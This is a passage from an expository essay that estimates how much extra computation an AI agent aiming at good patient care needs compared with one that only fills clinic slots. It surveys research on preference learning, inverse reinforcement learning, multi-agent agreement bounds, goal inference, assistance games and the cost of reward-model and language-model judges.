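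Their other reduction does not assume a hidden reward function, because people's preferences are sometimes cyclic. If most staff prefer timetable X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no timetable is best. Wang and colleagues instead look for a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that people prefer to any alternative at least half the time. If the three preferences are equally strong, this policy picks each timetable a third of the time. To find it, two copies of the learning algorithm play a game, each in its own copy of the environment, and a copy scores when people prefer its result. If people care only about how an episode ends, each copy can run a standard algorithm for changing rewards. But this version loses the saving in human time that the interface provided, because it needs a human comparison after every pair of episodes and so the human work grows with the training.

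### Learning from behaviour

Watching people takes less of their time than questioning them. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from the behaviour of an expert, such as an experienced receptionist. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, gave the first algorithms for doing this from ordinary recorded data with a guaranteed bound on the number of samples. The bound is polynomial in the size of the MDP and in a coefficient that measures how well the recordings cover the situations of interest. An agent that can also explore and query the expert can use reward-free exploration and then nearly the same algorithm. Lower bounds show that both methods use close to the fewest samples possible, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the problem is, in a certain sense, "not much harder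 than standard RL".

That sense is narrow, because the algorithms recover a set of goals instead of a single one. A reward of zero for everything always fits the observed behaviour, since it makes any behaviour optimal. Many less trivial functions fit too. If the receptionist offers an anxious patient Tuesday instead of Thursday, and nothing else depends on the choice, the offer is consistent with every reward function that values Tuesday at least as highly as Thursday. The difference in value could be 0.01 or 0.9, and an agent that later has to weigh the patient's anxiety against somebody else's lost pay needs to know how large it is.

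Zhao and colleagues also worked out when an agent can safely plan with an estimated reward function. The estimate should be close to the true reward under some nearly optimal policy and should never exceed it. The algorithm therefore estimates low where it has little data, so that the planner doesn't favor options only because their rewards were overestimated. They also show that a learned reward function can transfer to a new environment that is similar enough to the old one.

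All of this assumes that the expert behaves optimally, which receptionists and patients don't. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They treated behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, meaning whatever process turns wants into actions, including its errors. Any behaviour then has many explanations. A patient who books morning appointments and misses them may want to come but be forgetful, or may not want to come and be too polite to refuse. In the extreme case, a planner that always picks the best option under one reward function behaves exactly like a planner that always picks the worst option under the opposite reward function.

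More data can't separate these explanations, because they predict the same actions in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that absurd ones are about as simple as the true one. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a few symbols to a program, and a planner that ignores goals can reproduce the behaviour with almost no added length. The missing information has to come from assumptions about how people make mistakes. The unknown curve in Wang and colleagues' work is a mild case of the same problem, because it describes how people err when they compare things.

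An agent with a hidden goal therefore needs a good model of human error, which sample complexity doesn't measure. It may need only a polynomial number of observations if it has such a model, but otherwise it can't learn whether patients want the appointments they miss, however long it watches the clinic.

### Agreement between many people and machines

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Aran Nayebi (2026) has tried to calculate what it takes for many people and AI systems to reach agreement. The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is actual, exchange messages, and update their beliefs. They agree when, for every objective, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, with probability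 greater than 1 − δ. The quantity ν measures how far apart their initial beliefs are.

Nayebi proves that in the worst case every possible method of communication needs at least on the order of

M·N²·log(1/ε) bits.

This holds even if the agents have unlimited computing power. For methods in which each message changes beliefs only gradually and the agents first construct a shared starting point in a particular way, the bound rises to M·N²·(Dν + log(1/ε)). In the other direction, Nayebi gives a procedure for agents with unlimited computing power that always reaches agreement within about

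M·N²·D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

Nayebi describes the lower and upper bounds as closely matched for the gradual methods, up to polynomial terms, but those terms can be large. With ten objectives, five agents and ε = δ = 0.1, the general lower bound is about 830 bits, while the second term of the upper bound is nearly 800 billion messages. Since 830 bits would fit in a text message, the lower bound alone isn't much of an obstacle for such a group.

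The computation required can grow exponentially for several reasons. If the state consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, D is over a billion, so even a bound that is linear in D becomes enormous. M is just as large if people need a separate objective for every state, which is the case Nayebi has in mind when calling the encoding of "all human values" intractable. In Nayebi's procedure, agents with limited computing power also have to estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, which takes time that grows exponentially with D and N. In one example with two agents, a single objective and very loose standards of agreement, the procedure's upper limit on the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits, though a better procedure might need far fewer steps.

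Nayebi proves an exponential lower bound for the sampling approach, using rare events. If two agents' beliefs differ only about something with probability ν, they need about 1/ν samples before they are likely to encounter it. If ν shrinks exponentially as D grows, the number of samples grows exponentially. At 3,000 bookings a month, a department would wait almost three years to see one case of a symptom that occurs once in 100,000 bookings. But a doctor could tell the agent about the symptom, and the bound doesn't apply to agents that learn this way. Nayebi recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety and keeping the list of objectives short.

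None of these bounds depends on the objectives being hard to specify. Nayebi (2025) proved the general lower bound in an earlier version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. In that proof, each agent privately holds a whole number and the agents have to agree on a scaled sum, which a program can compute in one line. A hundred clinics that had to agree on the expected number of filled slots in each of fifty departments would face the same bound (N = 100, M = 50) as a hundred people discussing fifty moral principles.

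The framework also gives every agent the same objectives and assumes that any agent can work out a state's score once it knows what the state is. The agents disagree only about the facts. To represent a hidden goal, one has to treat what each person wants as a fact that only that person knows. That is a reasonable way to model patients' preferences about appointment times. It fits less well when patients don't know what they want, or when they disagree about what would count as good care even after sharing all their information.

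The care agent may still need more communication than the slot-filling agent, but only because its goal involves more objectives, more people or more relevant facts. The theorem doesn't establish whether human values have a large M. Frankena lists a few dozen values. If thousands of judgements about particular cases follow from a few dozen values, the agents might be able to agree on the values and derive the judgements from them. This isn't possible in the theorem's worst case.

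### When the agent has to learn again

Every algorithm described above stops after some number of episodes, questions or messages, so the agent needs to learn only once unless the clinic or its patients change. How much it must relearn then depends on what has changed.

If people's values change but the clinic works as before, the agent can reuse what it learned from exploring, because the data collected by the method of Jin and colleagues can be used with any new reward function. The agent needs only new comparisons and a new round of planning. In the earlier example, repeated learning raised the overhead ratio from 11 to 12. If nine-tenths of that learning is reusable exploration, the ratio rises only to 11.1. Agents can also reuse part of an earlier agreement. Nayebi's procedure handles each objective separately, so when one objective in a hundred changes, the agents don't need to revisit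 the other ninety-nine.

When the clinic changes, for example by moving half its appointments to video, both agents have to explore again. Without structure, the care agent's exploration could again take S times as long as the other agent's if it had to be ready for every goal. With a good list of features, the theorem of Wagenmaker and colleagues limits the difference to a factor that depends on the horizon.

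The agent also has to notice when people's values change. Wang and colleagues' interface assumes a single fixed reward function. It discards functions permanently and stops asking questions wherever the remaining ones agree. If patients came to want something different, the interface might already have discarded the right function and stopped asking. To notice such changes, the care agent has to keep asking questions whose answers it thinks it knows.

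Suppose half the patients prefer morning appointments, and the clinic wants to notice if that share rises to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about 190 answers. A department that takes 3,000 bookings a month and checks monthly would have to ask one question for every 15 or so bookings, and keep asking at that rate however long the agent has been running. Tracking several unrelated preferences takes more questions, or longer ones. The slot-filling agent doesn't need to ask any, because it sees whether each patient came.

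## Working out what people want and acting while unsure

The care agent has to infer what patients want using only what they say and do. Sample complexity measures how many observations the agent needs, but not how much computation it needs to interpret each one and to choose what to do while several interpretations are still possible.

### From actions to goals

Suppose the agent thinks a patient wants either an early appointment or her own doctor, and that the two are equally likely. She turns down Tuesday with a doctor she doesn't know and takes Thursday with her own. To update with Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the probability of each goal by the chance that someone with that goal would make this choice, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a patient in a hurry would choose Thursday 10% of the time, and a patient attached to her doctor would choose it 80% of the time, the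 probability that she wants her own doctor rises from 50% to 89%.

Finding the 10% and the 80% takes most of the computation. A patient in a hurry might still refuse Tuesday, perhaps because she is hoping for a cancellation on Monday. To estimate how often that happens, the agent has to solve the planning problem from her point of view, then solve it again for every other goal she might have. Researchers call this Bayesian inverse planning because it works backwards from actions to goals.

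With 100 candidate goals, interpreting each observation takes 100 planning runs. If each run compares 1,000 options at one unit each, as the slot-filling agent does for a timetable, one observation takes 100,000 units and a patient's last 20 bookings take two million. If the patient also chooses partly by guessing which of 100 rules the clinic uses to hand out slots, each of her planning runs contains 100 runs of the clinic's planning, and one observation takes ten million units.

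An agent could instead work out in advance what a person with each possible goal would do in every situation, and look up the answer when it observes an action. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, consider this intractable for all but the simplest problems. It also assumes that people plan to the end before they start, which they rarely do. Tan and colleagues model a person as a planner that searches up to some limit, acts on the best partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

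Their algorithm tracks a sample of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it:

1. It draws several hypotheses for each candidate goal and uses the limited planner to give each one a short plan.
2. When the person acts, it checks whether each plan already covers this moment, and runs the planner again only for those that don't.
3. It gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted what happened.
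4. When a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, it replaces the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones.

Suppose the agent in the clinic keeps ten hypotheses for each of the 100 goals, limits each search to 50 options and needs a new search only at every fifth observation. It then uses an average of 10,000 units per observation, a tenth of the original figure. Keeping only 100 hypotheses in total would reduce this to 1,000 units, but the agent would be more likely to discard the right goal early.

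Tan and colleagues compared their algorithm with planning for every goal in advance. The table gives the running times in seconds for four test problems. In the largest problem, which has about 10^30 possible states, an observer infers what attacks a hacker is carrying out on up to ten servers.

| Problem | Candidate goals | In advance: start-up | In advance: each observation | As needed: start-up | As needed: each observation |
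|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 2.2 | 0.00 | 13.0 | 1.80 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 3,326 | 0.12 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| Block words | 5 | 687 | 0.27 | 20.8 | 2.46 |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 18,038 | 0.75 | 375 | 6.60 |

In the three larger problems, planning as needed was also more accurate. After three-quarters of the observations, it ranked the true goal first in 74% to 91% of cases, while planning in advance did no better than chance in two of the three problems. In the tiny taxi problem, planning in advance was faster and more accurate.

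In the larger problems, the new algorithm cuts the start-up time by a factor of at least 30 but takes six to nine times as long for each observation. In block words, a system that could keep reusing its advance plans would make up for its longer start-up after about 300 observations. A clinic that sees the same few kinds of choice thousands of times a month might therefore do better to plan in advance, if the problem is small enough.

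The limited planner is also an assumption about how people make mistakes, which fills the gap that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. A player who was looking only a few steps ahead may waste her only key on the wrong door and still want the gem she can no longer reach. In a small pilot, eight people guessed players' goals at various points in ten games. The algorithm's probabilities correlated with their guesses at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a version of the advance planner. The assumption seems to suit mazes, but patients miss appointments for many reasons besides short-sighted planning. The algorithm also needs a finite list of possible goals, and nobody has such a list for good care.

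### How hard moral judgement can be

Complexity theory studies how fast the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Polynomial growth, by a fixed power of the size, usually counts as manageable, and exponential growth doesn't. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) collects such results for moral problems.

The result most relevant to how much computation evaluation takes is about judging a finished plan. Stenseke reports a 2020 finding by Lindner and colleagues that the difficulty depends heavily on the moral theory. If a plan is permissible whenever its actions and goals obey certain rules, checking it takes time proportional to its length. For principles about avoiding harm, the check is co-NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. A utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest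 problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A utilitarian who wants the best outcome has to search through the alternatives to make sure no plan is better. A judge who had to certify a timetable as the fullest possible would have to do the same. The extra computation comes from requiring the best, and either clinic agent can settle for a good timetable.

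Another of Stenseke's examples does separate the two goals. A customer at a salad bar with 30 ingredients can't judge each one separately, because sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but taste terrible together. To be sure of finding the best salad, the customer would have to imagine more than a billion combinations, which would take 34 years at one per second. Attended appointments roughly add up, so the slot-filling agent can often consider changes to a timetable one at a time. Good care is more like the salad, since a reminder call or a letter may reassure a patient, but getting both may convince her that something is seriously wrong.

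Reasoning about other minds adds its own hard problems. Inferring a goal from actions is a form of inference in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which others. For arbitrary networks, finding even an approximate answer is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. When several agents share a goal but observe different things, finding the best policy for each is NEXP-hard, so provably no polynomial-time method can solve every such problem.

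The care agent also has to keep checking whether people's wishes have changed. Stenseke compares a similar problem to running a kindergarten with fewer babysitters than children, where any unwatched child may be getting into mischief. If the agent can phone only ten patients a day while everyone else's wishes keep changing, it has to decide whom to phone next. In the general version of this problem, finding even an approximately optimal policy is PSPACE-hard.

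These are all worst-case results, but a clinic only needs a method that works for the cases it actually meets. If 30 yes-or-no facts form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, exact inference about the last takes roughly 120 steps, even though the facts can combine in about a billion ways. Finding the most probable explanation is also fast when that explanation is highly probable, as it may be for most patients who ask for a later slot. Many timetabling problems are also NP-hard, and clinics manage without perfect timetables, so a clinic's agent may not need to be the perfect moral machine that Stenseke concludes is impossible.

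Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality*, give a more specific reason why acting morally might take more computation. They represent a moral situation as a network whose nodes are the people or groups that matter and whose links show who directly affects whom. Its breadth, b, is the number of nodes plus the number of links. Its depth, H, is the number of steps ahead that the agent looks. Simulating one course of action takes computation proportional to b·H, because every step updates the whole network. With an allowance for comparing several courses of action, their simplified total is

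αb + βbH^p,

where α and β are constants and p is at least 1.

An agent with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between considering more people and looking further ahead. Suppose all three constants are 1 and the budget is 1,000 units. Ten people who all affect one another have 45 links between them, so b is 55 and the agent can look 17 steps ahead. With twenty people, b is 210 and the agent can look only 3 steps ahead.

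Kanwal and colleagues use a small model of content moderation to show how this can lead to bad decisions. A moderator can sanction only two extremists, or also sanction a person who connects them to more moderate users. When the moderator looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three scores better (−0.09 compared with −0.30). When it looks ten steps ahead, sanctioning all three scores worse (−0.72 compared with −0.58), because resentment has built up. A moderator that groups the three people together does no better, however far ahead it looks, because it can't treat the connector differently.

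The slot-filling agent can ignore people and things that don't affect attendance, so its network is smaller. This suggests that v rises with the quality of care the agent aims for. But the formula for computation is an assumption, and the minimum of b·H applies only to agents that simulate future events. Kanwal and colleagues themselves describe virtue ethics as a learned policy with a depth of zero, which moves the computation into training.

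### Finite brains and shared models

People make these judgements all day. A receptionist decides within a minute whether a caller's "routine" request can wait, so a minute of one brain's computation must be enough, however hard the worst case is. Stenseke proposes a similar "Moral Tractability Thesis", that human moral thinking can consist only of computations that are tractable for a human mind. If so, there is a limit to how much computation an agent needs to match a competent receptionist.

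That limit could still be high relative to p. A scheduling program may predict a timetable's results in a millisecond, while a brain does a great deal of computation in a minute. The receptionist also draws on decades of experience, which belong to L in the cost model.

The argument covers only the judgements people actually make. If the agent's goal is to do what ten members of staff would decide after a two-hour discussion, the limit rises from one person-minute to 1,200. If the goal is what people would want after ideal reflection, with all the facts and unlimited time, finite brains set no limit, because nobody has done that thinking. Kanwal and colleagues argue that a system that imitates human judgements risks copying their limitations, and that an AI system's moral reasoning should instead expand with its resources. An agent built on that principle would keep using more computation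 on judging as it became more capable, so its overhead might never fade.

Another reply to the claim of lasting overhead is that an agent with a simple goal has to do much of the same work. Whether a patient turns up depends on her shifts, her bus and how worried she is, so a slot-filling agent also has to understand what patients want if it is to do better than a statistical predictor. Similarly, in the intrusion problem that Tan and colleagues tested, a defender needs to know what a hacker is after but doesn't need to care about the hacker's welfare. Tan and colleagues also warn that governments and security companies could use goal inference for surveillance or manipulation.

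Suppose eight of the care agent's ten units of judging go into predicting how patients will react, and the slot-filling agent needs the same predictions. Those eight units then count towards p for both agents, so p rises from 1 to 9, v falls from 10 to 2, and the overhead ratio drops from 11 to about 1.2.

How much the two agents share depends on how demanding the simple goal is. Existing schedulers fill slots using a no-show predictor that contains no model of patients' reasons. An agent that had to win patients from rival clinics and negotiate with their employers would need a much richer model of people, but it might never need to know whether patients understood their diagnosis. Christiano has pointed out that predicting what people will do differs from reporting what they think. The care agent may therefore have to do extra work even if both agents have the same model.

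### Planning with a hidden goal

The care agent has to act before it has finished working out what people want. Theorists model this situation as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on parameters that only the person knows, such as which doctor they prefer. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible set of parameters and updates these probabilities as the person acts.

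If the assistant knew the goal and the person's behaviour followed a fixed pattern, the assistant would face an ordinary MDP, with the person as part of the environment. It could solve this by working backwards from the last step, which takes about 50 million operations for 1,000 states, five actions and ten steps. Planning over a limited number of steps in an MDP is P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time.

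Hiding the goal turns the problem into a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent has to keep probabilities for the part of the state it can't see. The best action can depend on everything that has happened so far. If the person and the agent each have five possible actions, ten rounds can unfold in about 95 trillion ways. Planning over a limited number of steps in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) proved that it remains PSPACE-complete even when only the person's goal is hidden and the effect of every action is certain.

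The jump from P to PSPACE overstates the difference between the two clinic agents. The slot-filling agent's problem is an ordinary MDP only if the agent can see everything that affects attendance. If attendance depends on work shifts it can't see, its problem is a POMDP too.

Fern and colleagues also call the problems in their proof "quite pathological". In those problems, the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues therefore studied an easier class, in which the person is competent alone, accepts help that suits their goal and loses nothing by ignoring the rest. The assistant earns one point each time the person accepts its help.

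In these problems, the assistant does well with a short-sighted policy of offering whatever help is most likely to be useful right now. Its expected shortfall, compared with an assistant that knows the goal, is at most the entropy of the initial probabilities, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For 100 equally likely goals, the limit is 6.6 points in total. In the simplest case, where the goal completely determines what the person does, this limit holds because every wrong offer rules out at least half of the remaining probability. Suggesting a slot that a patient can refuse fits these conditions, but double-booking her without asking doesn't, because it can hurt her.

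The problem is harder when the person also adapts to the assistant. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a person and a robot cooking together, where only the person knows which meal to make. An earlier method treated the pair as a single planner that chose, at every step, an action for the robot and a rule for what the person would do for each meal they might want. If each of them can add bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing, two possible meals give 64 combinations per step, and ten meals give more than four million.

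Malik and colleagues realised that the planner doesn't have to try all those rules, because the person knows the goal. Once the planner has fixed how the robot would respond to each ingredient, it can calculate the person's best choice for each meal and ignore their other options. It then has to compare only the robot's four actions, and Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal. The method also works for people who make mistakes, provided the planner has a model of how their choices depend on the value of each option. In tests, it sped up exact planning by several orders of magnitude. In some solutions, the person deliberately chooses a slightly worse action because the robot can learn more about the meal from it. The planner still has to solve a problem with a hidden goal, so large cases can be intractable.

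*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that applies to every efficient method. In each round of its game, the person learns what they currently want and takes an action, and the assistant responds after seeing only that action. The two have to learn a shared code that sets the person's action for each want and the assistant's response to each action. With 30 wants, five actions and ten responses, there are about 10^26 possible codes.

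The algorithms run in polynomial time and, over many rounds, earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed code would have earned. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless fast randomised methods can solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check (RP = NP), which few computer scientists believe.

Showing that extra computation is unavoidable would take a lower bound of this kind, but this one depends on an unproved assumption and concerns lost reward instead of computation. The main difficulty is picking one response for each signal so that together the responses serve as many wants as possible. Inferring goals matters less, because the 63% limit applies even if one planner chooses both sides of the code. If patients had a free signal for every response, as they more or less do when they can talk, choosing the code would be trivial.

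### Assistants in practice

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant on a much larger game. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, easily learned to build houses from plans it could see. When the plan was hidden, assistants trained with PPO built at most 7% of the house.

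Laidlaw and colleagues thought PPO was failing because it had to learn to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. In their own algorithm, a neural network predicts what the person is building and what they will do next, and a separate search uses these predictions to simulate the results of each action. The network gives a probability for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 positions, which is only 11,000 numbers, instead of listing the possible houses.

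Working with a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, the assistant did just as well, because its network had learned to choose the actions that the search would have found. The hidden goal therefore made training harder but didn't require search at each later decision.

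They also found that near-perfect planners are poor models of people. Two such planners had prediction errors of 6.9 and 12.2, compared with about 2 for models that imitated recorded players. The most useful model for training the assistant combined imitation with some planning. Real players rated the finished assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

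The assistant has difficulty guessing which Minecraft house a person wants, but once it knows the plan, it can easily score its work by counting the blocks that still need changing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can amortise inference about a hidden goal, but it doesn't test a goal like good care, which would still take a lot of computation to evaluate even if patients had explained exactly what they wanted.

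For language models, most of the difficulty may lie in deciding when to stop asking questions. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on shopping, programming and professional tasks. In each test, a simulated user has a precise task in mind but begins with a vague request. For example, a user who wants a toy excavator for a small child might begin with "I need something to keep him busy". The model can ask questions until it decides to start work. After every turn, the model ranks 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation, and one of the 15 is the user's actual task.

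When the models committed to a task, they had on average ranked the right one first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in programming. Guessing would give about 7%, and people in the same setting reached 48%. Scores ranged widely, from 7% for the weakest model in programming to 61% for the strongest. With fully specified shopping tasks, all 14 models scored between 81% and 88%, so they could do the shopping when they knew what to buy.

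The models in this test are no longer the latest, and they ran with their reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The results therefore don't establish how much better a model would do with more computation. Asking more questions wasn't enough. The smallest Qwen model typically talked for six to nine turns but identified the right product only 16% of the time. Further training improved its results, though not to the human level.

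GPT-5.4 usually committed within about two turns. Dai and colleagues' scoring rule subtracts 0.02 points for each turn and adds about 0.11 for each place the right task moves up the list. Under this rule, another question is worth asking if it has even a one-in-five chance of moving the right task up one place.

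## Scoring plans with an expensive judge

Even if the care agent knows exactly what patients want, it has to work out how well each timetable provides it. The clinic example used an illustrative figure of ten units for v, the computation needed to evaluate one timetable. Developers of large language models have measured a similar quantity, because they train their models on many tasks where no program can check the answer.

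### From a candidate to a score

When a candidate is a language model's answer to a question rather than a timetable, generating the candidate and predicting its result are mostly one step, because the answer is the result. Scoring is still separate.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a scorer rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. This cycle repeats for hundreds of steps. After training, the model can send a single unscored answer, or it can use best-of-N sampling, which means writing N answers and sending the one with the highest score. The clinic agents choose timetables this way, with N = 1,000.

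*RL in the Wild* (2025) lists three common kinds of scorer. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as comparing a number with the right answer. If nobody can write a rule, developers can train a reward model, a network that scores behaviour in place of a human judge. It produces its score in one forward pass, a single run of the text through the network. Developers can also use a stronger language model as the judge, without training a reward model.

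A forward pass takes much less time than writing an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A reward model that reads a finished answer can process all the tokens together, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. A reward model loses this advantage if it writes out its reasoning before giving a score.

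*IRPM* (2026) measured the difference using three scorers built on the same network, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Scorer | Training the scorer | Scoring, per step | Whole reinforcement learning run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only a number | 21 hours | 133 seconds | 38 hours |
| Writes a critique of one answer, then a score | 82 hours | 210 seconds | 47 hours |
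| Writes out reasoning to compare two answers | 60 hours | 560 seconds | 108 hours |

The critique writer took 22 hours longer to train than the pairwise judge, but saved 61 hours in a single run.

*PAIR* (2026) describes a far smaller scorer, which does two simple calculations on numbers the language model has already computed while writing. Each score takes about 0.2 milliseconds. A typical run needs about 770,000 scores, which would take this scorer roughly two and a half minutes. A language-model judge would need about 107 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors that run these networks). The value of v therefore depends at least as much on the choice of scorer as on the goal.

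### How much of training goes into scoring

Writing the answers usually takes the most time. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that it took 49% of the time in each training step on ordinary tasks and 58% on tasks with long chains of reasoning. They cite other measurements of 70% to over 90%.

Several sources give the share of training time spent on scoring. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) covers training on answers that a program can check. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming and tasks that need a language-model judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an illustrative breakdown for a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and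 colleagues (2025) trained a model to give health advice. The last column of the table shows how long training takes compared with the same training if scoring took no time.

| Scorer | Share of training time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check, *CantoneseLLM v2* run | about 0.1% | 1.00 |
| Rule for mathematics answers | 5% | 1.05 |
| Language-model judge, 7 billion parameters | 7% | 1.08 |
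| Reward model, illustrative breakdown | about 10% | 1.1 |
| Tests run on generated code | 13% | 1.15 |
| Reasoning judge for health advice, 32 billion parameters | 70–80% | 3.3 to 5 |

Goals that a program can check don't always take less time to score. Testing code means running it, and in experiments by Gao and colleagues, about 5% of prompts led to code that ran until the 30-second limit. After they sped up the writing of code, testing rose to nearly 22% of training time. The 7% for the language-model judge also understates how much hardware it ties up. Training systems often reserve processors for the judge, sometimes a quarter of the total, and the one they monitored was busy only about 23% of the time on average.

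Of these tasks, health advice is the closest to the care agent's. Doctors had written about 11 criteria per question on average, and the judge reasoned about each criterion separately. Each step used 32 questions with four answers each, which required about 1,400 verdicts. Ye and colleagues gave the judge as many processors as training, and scoring still took most of the time. They then had the model grade its own answers, which shortened each step by up to 30%. The self-graded model also scored higher on a set of hard health questions, at 0.500 compared with 0.446 for the model trained with a separate judge.

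Developers can also reduce the time spent waiting for scores, though not the computation, by running the scorer while the model is still writing other answers. In one experiment in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), extra scoring lengthened a training step from 156 to 289 seconds, but only to 196 seconds when scoring overlapped with writing.

A smaller judge also saves computation. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to read verdicts from the internal state of a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, using 500 answers that GPT-4o had labelled for about $2.43. In a full training run, judging took 2.33 hours with this judge and 24.98 hours with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts. The whole run was only 21% shorter, because the judging was done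 in parallel and everything else took as long as before. The model trained with the small judge also scored higher on science questions (0.643 compared with 0.594, both up from 0.232). The comparison covers one family of models and one kind of task, but it suggests that the 70–80% for health advice reflects the choice of judge more than the least computation that kind of goal requires.

### When every candidate needs judging

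None of these measurements is a lower bound, but a simple one holds under strong assumptions. Suppose that judging one timetable gives no information about any other, and that no method that takes less computation than the judge gives any information about its scores. Then an agent that must be certain of finding the best of k timetables has to judge all k.

If the agent judges only 999 of 1,000 timetables before picking one, the last might be better than all the others, or worse. The agent sees the same scores either way, so it makes the same choice, which is wrong in one of the two cases. Judging a random sample doesn't solve this, because 20 timetables drawn from 1,000 include the best one only 2% of the time. Under these assumptions, the care agent can't avoid using 11,000 units per decision.

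But a clinic doesn't need the very best timetable. If the true scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 random timetables is on average 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. Judging 2% of the candidates therefore gives almost 60% of the improvement from judging them all.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a general limit of this kind. An agent chooses among options whose true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. It has the results of M pairwise comparisons, and a fraction p of all options is relevant to the question at hand. Its average improvement over a blind choice is at most

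σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

Like the simple bound, the proof relies on the fact that an option nobody has compared is average as far as the agent knows, so choosing it gains nothing on average. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by less than 40%. Finding the best option therefore takes effort proportional to the number of options, but getting most of the benefit takes far less.

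Real goals can also violate the assumptions. If a clinic can send any combination of 30 reminders, and each one helps or harms independently of the rest, the agent can find the best combination with 31 judgements, one of sending no reminders and one of sending each reminder alone. The effects of care often aren't independent, as in the salad bar example. More often, the agent can avoid the bound because the judge's score is correlated with something easy to compute, such as patients' waiting times.

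### A cheap filter before the judge

Suppose the care agent has a proxy that takes 0.1 units per timetable, such as a formula that combines waiting times with how many patients see their own doctor. It can then choose in two stages:

1. It generates 1,000 timetables and predicts their results, which takes 1,000 units.
2. It scores all of them with the proxy, which takes 100 units.
3. It passes the 20 with the highest proxy scores to the judge, which takes 200 units.

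The total is 1,300 units instead of 11,000, so the overhead ratio falls from 11 to 1.3.

The agent's loss depends on how well the proxy predicts the judge's score. If the two scores are jointly normal, a standard model for related quantities, and have a correlation of 0.8, the timetable with the highest proxy score is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean by the proxy, but only 0.8 × 3.2, or about 2.6, in true value. The table gives the average gain in true value for several correlations.

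| Correlation | Proxy alone (1,100 units) | Proxy, then judge 20 (1,300 units) | Judge all (11,000 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Even a mediocre proxy is useful if a judge checks the options it ranks highest. At a correlation of 0.8, the two-stage filter loses only about 0.05 standard deviations compared with judging every timetable. The best timetable gets through the filter about four times in five, and when it doesn't, one of the 20 that do is usually almost as good.

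The calculation assumes that the proxy is as reliable for unusual timetables as for ordinary ones, which may not be true. The best plan might leave a slot empty for emergencies. A proxy that counts filled slots ranks every such timetable low, so none reaches the judge, even if the proxy works well for most other timetables. The agent can check for this by sending the judge five randomly chosen rejected timetables with each decision. That takes another 50 units and raises the ratio to 1.35, and the agent has to keep doing it because patients and timetables change.

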